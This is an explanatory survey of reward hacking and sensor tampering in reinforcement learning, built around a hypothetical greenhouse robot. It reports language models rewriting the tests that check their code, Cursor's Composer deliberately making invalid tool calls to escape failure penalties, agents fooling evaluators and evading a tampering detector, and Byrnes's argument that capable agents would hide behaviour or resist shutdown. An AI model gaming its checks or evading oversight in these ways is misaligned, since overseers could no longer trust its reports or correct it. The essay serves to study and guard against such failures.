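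A larger bonus made the rewarded behavior start earlier more reliably than it made the behavior spread faster. For rewarded words in health answers, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70. The rise from 20% to 60% of answers took 29 steps with the smallest bonus, 18 with a middle one and 20 with the largest. In the format run, the rise from 20% to 30% took about 140 steps regardless of the bonus. This format was hard for the model, which produced it only 66% of the time even when asked directly.

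Earlier training can also determine whether a model finds an exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle along with the program that checked the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the others on about 15,600 example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. After that, most of the larger models learned the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, though Llama 3.1 8B never did. In a separate test that held the number of examples constant, models began cheating sooner when a larger share of the examples cheated. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* similarly reports that Qwen models learned to exploit coding tests very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits.

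Khalifa and colleagues kept every solution that passed the tests, a common way of filtering, so the cheating examples got into their data. A team that trains a new greenhouse robot on the highest-scoring logs of an old one could pass on a tampering habit in the same way.

### Failed attempts, retreat and return

An exploit can also seem to disappear before it becomes dominant. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small language models overwrite the function that tested their code. The models often rewrote the tests from the first step, but most rewrites failed because they contained checks that the model's own code couldn't pass. Between about step 10 and step 25, the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. Then they returned to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. By the end of training, one model rigged 99.9%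 of the test problems and the other 78.9%. The pattern appeared in both models across five random seeds.

By step 20, training had removed only the version of the behaviour that earned no reward, though someone who checked the logs then might have concluded that the behaviour was gone. Counting visible exploits may also miss earlier changes in the model. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studies one such change, in which a model learns to judge whether its work is correct and to predict whether the reward program will accept it.

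Wu and Tang tested whether models went back to rigging tests because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. Given easier problems, the stronger model kept solving them honestly, but the weaker one still went back to rigging tests. They also limited how many correct solutions per step could contribute to the update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10, out of 256 attempts, shortened both models' retreat from rigging tests.

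Prime Intellect's experiments support this. The model took 38 steps to put the hidden word in half its answers when the visible task was almost impossible, but 77 when it could steadily improve at that task. It also learned the exploit faster when the visible task was already too easy, since it had nothing else left to gain.

In a failed attempt, the greenhouse robot's probe might land on the rim of the tank and read 0. The robot would learn to avoid the move. If a pump later failed and watering no longer raised the reading, the robot would lose less by trying the tank again, and this time the probe might fall in.

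### From parallel attempts to one robot

Training steps don't convert into days of service. In Wu and Tang's runs, 25 steps contain 6,400 attempts. If each ten-minute reading counted as one attempt, the greenhouse robot would need about 44 days to make as many. But a robot that uses Q-learning can change its preference after one tampered reward, as in the earlier example. GRPO compares several attempts from the same starting point, and a single robot can't keep returning the greenhouse to its state at nine o'clock to make sixteen attempts from there.

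The evaluator is also reset for every attempt at a coding problem. Unlike a probe left in the tank, a rigged test doesn't affect the next score, so exploits become common only once the policy has learned to repeat them. Language models have an advantage here because they have already been trained on a great deal of test code. A newly trained arm controller has no comparable knowledge of moisture probes, although a robot that uses a language model to plan might.

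The lessons about competition and chance are more likely to apply to a robot, because its learning rule also strengthens the rewarded actions it happens to sample. Months of almost no tampering wouldn't show that the robot is safe, and a team that inspects the policy only occasionally could miss the whole rise in tampering. Two identical robots might start tampering at very different times, so a trial in which one doesn't tamper is weak evidence about the other. The team should also look more closely when working without tampering stops earning reward. None of these runs involved a physical sensor, so they make these precautions reasonable but don't show how often a robot would need them.

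Delaying the onset helps much less in a robot that never stops learning. Developers normally freeze a language model before people use it, so they can stop training before the exploit becomes dominant and release that version, though some coding models keep training on live feedback. For a continual learner, a delay of 96.6% would only postpone the problem. The team also can't arrange the robot's tasks in a safer order when which beds are dry depends on the weather.

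## What has been seen on physical robots

The best-known cases of robots exploiting a camera or a height measurement happened in simulation. Policies have also exploited faulty rewards on real robots, but in the cases closest to sensor tampering, the camera worked and the error came from a neural network that evaluated its images.

### The gripper and the brick

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports a gripper that placed itself between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. Both this report and the accompanying paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the robots as simulated. The agent had no programmed reward. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that was closer to the goal, and the system fitted a reward function to those choices.

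The trick fooled the human evaluators, and OpenAI doesn't report how long it went on before the team noticed. The team fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. In another task from the same project, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices over some 70 hours of experience, so the evaluator saw only a small part of what it did.

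The flipped brick is also from a simulation. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) wanted an arm to stack one Lego brick on another. They gave it an intermediate reward of 0.25 once the first brick was at least 3 cm above the table, assuming the arm would have to be holding it. But their program calculated this reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent collected it by flipping the brick over. DeepMind (2020) later explained that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face.

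Popov and colleagues noticed the problem while designing the reward, but they don't say how much training had passed by then. The height measurement was accurate but a badly chosen metric, like the reward for wetness that floods a bed. A real arm would need extra instruments to locate the bricks, as they point out, and it could disturb those too.

### Fooling a classifier of success

Many robot learning systems get their reward from a classifier, a network trained to distinguish images of a finished task from images of an unfinished one. The classifier outputs a probability of success, and the reward is based on it. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, shows an arm that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. The arm didn't complete the task, but it learned to move in a peculiar way that made the classifier output 1.0. Singh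 doesn't say whether this arm was real or simulated, or when the researchers noticed.

The camera was working, but the reward depended on both the camera and the classifier, and the arm's movement made their combined reading false. This is similar to the simulated runner that dips its body to get a false reading from its speed sensor.

A classifier is reliable only on images similar to its training images, and a policy trained to raise the classifier's output will tend to find images unlike them. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a fixed classifier prevents this only if its examples of failure cover every state the robot could reach.

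VICE, short for variational inverse control with events, gets its examples of failure from the robot's own attempts. The user supplies only images of success. The method then alternates between two steps:

1. It trains the policy to maximise the classifier's current output.
2. It retrains the classifier to distinguish the user's images from images that the policy has produced, all of which count as failures.

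If the classifier sees equal numbers of both, its best possible output for an image x is

g(x) / (g(x) + π(x))

where g(x) is how common such images are among the user's examples and π(x) is how common they are among the policy's. Suppose the peculiar arm movement appears in 10% of the policy's images, and only 0.1% of the user's images look anything like it. After retraining, the classifier's output for the movement falls to about 0.01, and the movement stops paying. The cycle ends when the policy's images look just like the user's. At that point the output is 0.5 for everything, because the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

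VICE cannot correct tampering that produces a convincing image of success. If a gripper in front of an object looks exactly like one of the user's examples, retraining cannot separate them. A similar method in the greenhouse, with readings of about 35 as its examples of success, would soon stop rewarding the reading of 100 from the water tank. But it would still reward a robot for sticking the probe in a damp sponge that reads 35.

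The method also needs a lot of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that tasks learned from a camera need about 50,000 success images and millions of steps of experience. Their version starts with about 80 images, and a person labels 25 to 75 more during training. At fixed intervals, the person is shown one image from those collected since the last question, the one the classifier rated most likely to be a success. They chose this rule because a policy exploits false successes, and only images with high ratings can be false successes. Asking about the images the classifier was least sure of did not work well.

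With this version, real robots learned to push a mug onto a coaster, shelve books and drape a cloth over a box in one to four hours. In the mug task, the robot asked 25 questions in just over an hour, or about one every two and a half minutes, so a person would see a highly rated false success within minutes. A robot that kept learning for a year at that rate would ask about 210,000 questions.

### Exploited rewards on a real arm

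*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) reports the clearest case on hardware. The robot was a Sawyer arm over a basket of objects. People watched recordings and drew curves showing how close the robot was to its goal, and a neural network learned to predict those curves from images. In the early rounds, the policies often exploited what the researchers call "delusions", meaning high predicted rewards for unwanted behaviour.

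The people running the robot noticed these delusions by watching it. They drew new curves for the affected episodes, retrained the reward network and trained a new policy. Each task typically needed two or three rounds of this. Cabi and colleagues don't describe the behaviours or say how long each one lasted.

Because the arm learned from stored recordings, its policy didn't change while it was running, so a delusion couldn't grow stronger during a session. The repair also corrected past data, since the corrected network assigned new rewards to all the recordings. But the greenhouse robot's replay buffer holds raw probe readings, and any wrong readings stay there until someone finds and deletes them.

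### Vision-language models as judges

Since then, developers have begun to replace task-specific classifiers with vision-language models, which are general models that take images and text as input. Given a video and an instruction such as "close the box", the model judges whether the robot succeeded. This saves the work of collecting examples, but the judgements are often wrong. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer as asked. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording the instruction can also change the reward for the same movement.

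In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to put a nut on a peg, using a vision-language model to judge every step. The reward rose throughout training, but the arm never completed the task.

The remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before training starts. It cuts a few successful demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, so that most show an unfinished task. A second model receives the judge's mistakes on these clips and writes a new instruction, which the program keeps if the judge scores better with it. The score gives a hundred times as much weight to rejecting unfinished clips as to accepting finished ones.

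| Simulated task | Unfinished clips judged a success, before and after | Finished clips judged a success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 26.1%, 0% | 100%, 68.8% |
| Putting a nut on a peg | 5.3%, 0% | 0.6%, 14.9% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0%, 0% | 0%, 41.3% |
| Fitting a square nut | 1.4%, 0% | 33.3%, 6.7% |

In the nut-on-peg task, the original instruction led the judge to reward unfinished clips more often than finished ones. The 5.3% figure comes from demonstration clips, but while the arm was training, the judge gave many false positives, which the researchers blame for its failure.

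Gumbsch and colleagues also tested the method on a real Franka arm that learned to put a lid on a pot as it practiced. After about 100 episodes, the arm trained with the rewritten instruction had a success rate 20% higher than the arm trained with the original one. They attribute the lower rate to frequent false positives. Here a physical robot did learn from false rewards, but they don't describe the arm settling into a particular way of fooling the judge.

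The zero false-positive rates apply only to clips from demonstrations. Unlike VICE, Demo2Reward doesn't learn from the policy's own failures, and the instruction stays fixed during training. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that it may fit the demonstrations too closely to work well if the scene later looks different, as a greenhouse does when its plants grow.

A stricter threshold is a simpler remedy. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives on 40 human-labelled trajectories. But the classifier in Singh's example gave a failed attempt a success probability of 1.0, so the attempt would have passed this threshold too.

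### When success and failure rise together

A policy can exploit its reward without its success rate falling, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack*. They trained simulated policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a vision-based reward model. The policies got better at opening the middle drawer, but they also opened the upper drawer instead more often. Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row below.

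| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of the middle drawer | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer's overall accuracy hid the problem. In simulation, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the rate fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

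Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the starting policy. If the penalty has strength β, the best policy multiplies each attempt's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Under a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. Before training, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together. Most attempts were failures that achieved little, and training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

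If every attempt earned its group's average reward and β were 0.5, success would rise from 17% to 30%, and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The trained policies reached about 27% and 25%, respectively.

The same comparison can serve as a check before training. A team runs the starting policy, has a person label the outcomes and checks whether any kind of failure scores above the average. The result matched the effect of training in all nine of the paper's studies, though two of those predictions were made after training. On videos from the real arm, the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures scored 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all its attempts. Training on the real arm would probably have favoured the wrong drawer too, but nobody tried it.

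The corrected images in the last row come from a repair that works only in simulation, because it needs a simulated copy of the robot's surroundings, which a greenhouse robot doesn't have. After each attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, renders the scene again and scores the new images. The arm then gets no reward for opening the wrong drawer.

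### Whether the whole process has happened on a robot

None of these studies documents a long-running physical agent that found a tampering action by exploring and then kept using it. Cabi and colleagues' arm came close, but people corrected its reward between rounds of training. None of the studies describes a real robot that moved or covered its camera or exploited a contact sensor.

Gupta, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran the closest test of the greenhouse conditions, in *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning*. A real three-fingered hand learned overnight to sort beads and turn a valve, with nobody present and nothing to reset the scene. Its reward came from a classifier that, as in VICE, treated the policy's own images as failures. The paper reports no tampering. By morning the hand could do its tasks from all or most starting positions, so it hadn't learned to tamper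 instead of doing them. But the paper describes the workspace as small and the tasks as somewhat simplistic.

An overnight run is also too short to show that tampering is rare. If tampering is equally likely at every moment, a run without it rules out, with 95% confidence, only average waits for tampering shorter than about a third of the run's length. A 12-hour run rules out average waits under about four hours, and a four-hour run rules out those under about 80 minutes. Estimates of the wait for the greenhouse robot ranged from 13 minutes to 51 years. To rule out an average wait of one year, a team would need about three robot-years without tampering.

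Most experiments last less than a night, with people present. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), robots went from about 30% to 90% success on four tasks within 200 episodes, and the system includes a procedure for people to guide exploration. Someone standing beside the arm can stop an odd movement before it becomes a habit. Laboratories also limit what a robot can reach. For safety, Cabi and colleagues kept the gripper inside a space 35 cm wide, 35 cm deep and 15 cm high, which presumably kept it away from the cameras around the robot's cage.

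Researchers may also see such behaviour without reporting it. Popov and colleagues mention the flipped brick in part of one sentence, and Cabi and colleagues give the delusions one short paragraph. Both teams treated these behaviours as faults to fix while getting a robot to work, and neither recorded when the faults began or how fast they spread.

An unattended robot could also tamper with its sensors undetected, because its log would show high rewards. Luo and colleagues found the wrong-drawer failures because they checked which drawer had moved instead of relying on the reward.

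## Deployed systems that learn from live feedback

Few robots keep learning while they work, but some commercial software does. The company behind the code editor Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses, and has described two exploits that Composer learned this way. In both cases, Composer changed which of its results counted towards the reward. This is the company's own account, and no physical sensor was involved, but the exploits are useful evidence because Composer was learning from people who were using it commercially.

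### Composer's broken tool calls

Composer is a model that writes and edits code on request. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They therefore also train Composer on real sessions. In each cycle, they collect billions of tokens (word fragments) from sessions with the current version, turn users' responses into rewards and update the model's weights. They then test the new version and release it if they find no significant drop in performance. The cycle takes about five hours, so they can release several versions a day.

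Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. The training program originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to deliberately make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward for failing.

Composer could learn to break calls without "deliberately" planning to escape punishment. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1 (Cursor hasn't published its real numbers), and Composer can either make a real attempt or break the call. On a hard task, where 20% of real attempts succeed, a real attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so a simple policy-gradient update makes real attempts less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely, even though the program never trains on them. On an easier task, where 80% of real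 attempts succeed, the average is +0.6 and broken calls become less likely.

Cursor closed the loophole by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the example, a broken call now earns −1, which makes it worse than a real attempt with any chance of success. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they found the problem.

A greenhouse could have the same loophole. To keep its data clean, its control program might discard readings whenever the probe's cable comes loose. If the program also subtracts the usual reading of 35 before each update, a dry bed that reads 20 counts as −15, while a discarded reading has no effect. The robot could then learn to pull the cable loose over dry beds. Its log would never show an unusually large reward, so an alarm for suspiciously high readings would not detect the habit.

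### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. At one point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues report that the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward function, and that the editing rate would have dropped steeply if they had done nothing. They noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. They don't describe the quirk or the new formula.

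This exploit is more like gaming a badly chosen metric than tampering, since the program correctly recorded that Composer had made no edit. The broken tool calls resemble tampering more closely because they kept failures out of the training data.

Avoiding risky edits can also improve the figures that a company uses to judge its model. In a live comparison, training on user responses made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. If the first figure counts only edits that Composer made, a model could raise it by skipping the difficult ones. Cursor therefore needed to track how often Composer made edits, though nothing suggests that skipping edits explains its result.

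### Two systems with no reported exploit

Cursor Tab, the company's code-completion tool, learns on an even shorter cycle. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, need 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. They illustrate the reward with a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

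0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so Tab does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

Tab can avoid a penalty by holding back, as Composer did with its questions. But Tab's designers want it to show nothing when it can't tell what the user will do next, and they chose the threshold themselves. Their actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion, which presumably makes it harder to collect reward with trivial completions.

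The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the two models handled similar traffic, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab therefore seems to have dropped mostly suggestions that users would have rejected. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report no exploit and don't describe any tests designed to find one.

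Lyft's program for matching drivers to riders estimates how much an available driver at each place and time will earn over the next few hours, and it updates these estimates every few seconds. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the update, which has the same form as the Q-learning rule. The fare is the reward, the next state is the driver's situation at the end of the trip, and longer trips are discounted more. A driver who stays idle earns 0, so the estimate for that place falls slightly.

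Lyft tested the program for a month in 2021 by switching whole regions back and forth between the old and new methods, because it couldn't divide users into two groups without both groups sharing the same drivers. It assigned time slots at random in one week, swapped them in the next, and discarded the data from around each switch. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after the new method started, so the slots had to be unusually long. The share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3% and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft then introduced the program in all its markets.

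Lyft's program has little opportunity to falsify its reward, since it matches drivers with riders but can't change what a rider pays. The trial also measured riders' ratings, which the reward doesn't include. The team calculated driver values as a weighted sum of simple factors because it considered deep neural networks too opaque for such a critical system. But the trial could only test the program as it behaved in 2021, and the program's estimates have kept changing since then. Azagirre and colleagues admit that an algorithm that changes itself is hard to trust.

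### A cooling controller with real sensors

The deployed system most like the greenhouse robot is a controller for cooling large buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) reports tests of it on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller received 50 sensor values and chose 12 settings for the chiller plant, the equipment that cools the building's water. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. To explore, it favoured actions whose predicted effect on energy use was uncertain, and the team retrained it every day on all the data collected so far.

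The controller in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems* used about 9% less energy than the usual control program at one site and 13% less at the other. The paper does not describe any sensor tampering. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the trials lasted about three months per site and classes them as field experiments, not as a broad, lasting deployment.

Three safeguards limited what the controller could do. It considered only settings within fixed bounds. It then rejected any that its neural networks predicted would push a sensor value, such as a temperature, past a limit. Finally, the building's management system checked the chosen action and could change it. These safeguards protect the building and the people in it, but the second relies on sensor readings. If a temperature sensor reads too low, the networks may learn to predict that a room will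 stay cool when it won't.

The controller also could not physically move a sensor. It could still, in principle, have exploited its reward, which counted only the chiller plant's energy. Sending out warmer water might save energy at the plant but make fans elsewhere in the building work harder, and the reward would omit the fans' extra energy even though it would appear on the whole building's bill.

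Daily retraining gives engineers some time to catch a false reading. A month of data contains around 10,000 examples, so a single false reading would have little effect. A sensor that stayed wrong for a full day would add 288 false examples, but the engineers could delete them before the next update. The greenhouse robot learns from every reading as it arrives, so engineers have no time to remove a false one first.

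The team alternated daily between the learned controller and the usual program so that both would face similar weather. This kind of comparison could fail in the greenhouse. If the learned policy left the probe in the water tank on Monday, the ordinary watering program would also get a reward of 100 on Tuesday, and the two would look equally good.

Google's data centre cooling system may be a larger example. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) traces it to a 2016 tool that recommended ways to save energy. Cooling Post, a trade news site, reports that the later system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and that the local control system verifies its actions before carrying them out. This verification can stop a dangerous command but doesn't by itself reveal a false sensor reading. The *Survey* doesn't count the system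 as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar.

### Should deployed agents keep learning?

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, want far more agents to learn from the world in this way. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that agents trained on human judgements can't discover strategies that the judges fail to appreciate. They propose rewards grounded in measurements instead, such as energy use, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. An agent meant to improve someone's fitness might learn from the person's heart rate, sleep and step count over many months.

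Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network combine several such measurements into a reward, with the user's satisfaction adjusting the combination over time. A badly chosen reward could then "often be incrementally corrected", as when people change a target after they notice others gaming it. They concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

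Behdin and colleagues want deployed agents never to stop learning. In response to safety concerns, they argue that a fixed policy isn't a safe alternative, because it either gets worse as the world changes or needs people to step in, which has its own risks. They recommend constant monitoring, a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves, and tests during development with distorted rewards and observations.

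Behdin and colleagues make their case only for rewards that can be trusted, such as acceptance rates and revenue. Composer shows how hard it is to check in advance whether a reward can be trusted. Even if its users responded honestly, the reward became misleading once the model learned which examples the program threw away. Behdin and colleagues would also like agents to decide when and how to update without human intervention. Cursor tests every new version of Composer before releasing it, and an agent that updated itself freely would lose that check.

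Cursor defends live learning by arguing that users expose exploits, because they notice when a model that cheats leaves their work undone, whereas a simulation just gives it a higher score. Jackson and colleagues conclude that "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report", which the company can use to improve its training. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is true, but the condition fails when a model can exploit the reward.

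Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that this kind of repair works for now. In his reply to Silver and Sutton, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he calls it "the usual agent debugging loop", in which developers train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. He expects the loop to fail once agents can plan well enough, because such an agent would treat a coming repair as an obstacle and could hide its behaviour or make itself hard to switch off.

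One of his examples is sensor tampering. If an agent's reward depends on the steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the agent can take the tracker from its owner and attach it to a paint shaker. He thinks letting the user's feedback adjust the reward doesn't solve this, because the agent can also pressure the user into giving good feedback. He adds that a flexible way of choosing between reward functions doesn't help if every available function leads to dangerous behaviour.

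Byrnes offers an argument about future agents, not an experiment, and he acknowledges that he has no solution. His claim that every grounded reward fails under a sufficiently capable agent is much stronger than the Composer case could support. But his concern that developers may remove the visible warning signs and believe they have solved the problem also applies to simpler systems. Something similar happened in REALab, where an agent learned to evade a tampering detector without any advanced planning.

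A repair has this effect only if it removes the advantage of the behaviour. Cursor's fix did so because software can recognise every malformed tool call, so the model no longer gained by making one deliberately. If a penalty applies only when somebody notices the probe in the tank, tampering is still rewarded the rest of the time.

### When nobody complains about the sensor

A user's complaint can expose an exploit because the user sees the result independently of the reward. Composer's users can read the code and try it out, and they currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, well within the five-hour update cycle. But Jackson and colleagues say monitoring caught the unnecessary questions, and they don't say a user complaint revealed either exploit. A user may see nothing wrong with a polite question. The company can describe only the exploits it has found, so its two examples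 don't show what share users or monitoring would catch.

Complaints will probably come later as tasks get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect that users will leave future agents working in the background and check on them only every few hours or less often. Feedback should be clearer, because users will judge finished work, but less frequent. If the company kept releasing updates every five hours, an exploit could persist through more updates before anyone reacted.

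In the greenhouse, it may be days before anyone downstream reacts. If the seedlings take three days to wilt visibly after the probe goes into the tank, the robot will have received 432 false readings by then. In the earlier Q-learning example, that many tampered rewards raise the estimated value of tampering to 987 out of a possible 1,000. The wilting shows that something is wrong, but only when the habit is almost fully formed, and the cause is still unclear because a blocked hose or a disease could have the same effect.

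In a building's cooling system, people can notice a false reading from one sensor much sooner than a false reading from another. If a false temperature reading leaves an office at 29 °C, the people in it will complain that afternoon. If the energy meter reads 10% too low, the office stays comfortable, and the error might only show up on the electricity bill weeks later, if the utility company uses a different meter.

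Silver and Sutton's proposed rewards vary in the same way. A person who reports whether a cake tasted good has tasted it. The owner of a step tracker would certainly notice if it were attached to a paint shaker, but might not notice if the agent kept recommending exercises that make the tracker overcount. People can't tell by breathing whether a carbon dioxide sensor is reading slightly low.

Complaints also become less reliable when they feed into the reward, as Cursor, Silver and Sutton all intend. The agent then has an incentive to prevent complaints, which it may be able to do without fixing the problem. A greenhouse robot penalised for every report of a dry bed could learn to water only the beds nearest the door, where the staff look first. Its owners would do better to have someone inspect randomly chosen beds every day, and to compare the results with the probe's readings before the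 robot learns from those readings.

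## Limits on what the agent may try

Inspections find tampering only after the robot has done it. Designers can also try to keep the robot from discovering how to tamper by limiting what it may do while it learns. Researchers call such limits safe-exploration constraints. Most are meant to prevent collisions and broken machinery, where it is fairly clear what counts as an accident. Putting the probe into the tank breaks nothing, so either somebody has to think of it beforehand or the method has to cover dangers that nobody listed.

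### A limit on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a second number, the cost, alongside the reward. The agent looks for the policy that does best on reward among those that keep the expected cost below a limit d:

maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + …] subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + …] ≤ d

A common way to keep an agent's average cost within a limit is to subtract the cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the reward. The program raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below.

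Suppose the designers count each time the robot takes the probe away from the beds, and allow an average of one removal per 1,000 readings, or about one a week. The robot can drop the probe in the tank on Monday, collect a reward of 100 at every reading until the following Monday, and stay within the limit. Even a brief visit could matter, because a single tampered reward can change the policy. Counting every reading taken in the tank would be better, but λ would then have to exceed 65 to cancel the gain, and it starts to rise only after violations have occurred. Setting the limit to zero doesn't solve this if the robot has to learn from experience which actions count toward the limit.

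*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that common methods generally do not guarantee that the agent respects its constraints during learning. The paper builds on a method that guarantees this with high probability. Policies trained this way in simulation controlled a real humanoid robot and flew a small drone between waypoints without collisions. However, the programs used in these tests did not meet all the assumptions behind the guarantee.

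To explore safely, the agent in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps several sampled models of how the world responds to its actions, and must satisfy the constraints under all of them at once. Under certain regularity conditions, this keeps the agent safe throughout learning with high probability, and the method also worked on real robot hardware. In the greenhouse, it might stop the arm from swinging near the tank while the models' predictions of how far it will swing still differ. But this helps only if the designers have already defined a probe in the tank as a violation.

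The cost also needs its own sensor. Suppose the program computes it from the moisture probe, adding 1 whenever the probe reads below 20. A probe in the tank never reads below 20, so tampering both raises the reward and removes the cost. A camera that checks where the probe is would avoid this, provided the robot can't reach the camera. Otherwise the robot could lower its recorded cost by blocking the view.

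### Shields

A shield is a separate program that stops forbidden actions before they happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds one from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of how the environment can respond. The program treats these as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. It finds the situations from which the agent can stay safe forever, then permits only actions that keep the agent in them. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it.

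The example is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93 litres. If the agent opened the valve at 94 litres and nothing flowed out, the tank could reach 100 litres by the time the agent could close it.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces its rules and blocks an action only when the action could lead to a violation under the model. They tested it in grid worlds, a simulated car, the video game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and several learned faster.

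The proof holds only while the environment behaves as the model predicts. If something happens that the model rules out, the construction counts the shield as having won, and the guarantee no longer applies. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for such a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

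For the greenhouse, an engineer could write the rule "while the gripper holds the probe, the arm must stay over the beds". A shield could enforce it using the angles of the arm's joints, without relying on the moisture reading. The arm could then never carry the probe to the tank. But the rule wouldn't prevent tampering with a hose left dripping beside the probe, or with a bucket of water that someone left among the seedlings, because the arm would stay over the beds in both cases. A stricter rule could permit only movements from an approved list. This would block even tampering that nobody foresaw, but it would also prevent the robot from discovering a better way to water.

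Behdin and colleagues cite shielding, among other safe-learning methods, as evidence that adaptation and safety are compatible. However, changes that make a fixed policy outdated can also make a shield's model outdated, so someone has to keep updating the model.

Similar filters exist for real robots. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes one that substantially reduced constraint violations on an arm with seven joints and a humanoid with nineteen, without measurably worsening their normal performance. Such a reduction may be enough for a limit meant to reduce wear, but not for one meant to prevent tampering.

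### A person who blocks actions

A person can recognise tampering that no written rule covers. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had someone watch a learning agent play Atari games for about 4.5 hours and block every action that would lead to a catastrophe. For each blocked action, the agent received a penalty and the program carried out a safe action instead. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over permanently.

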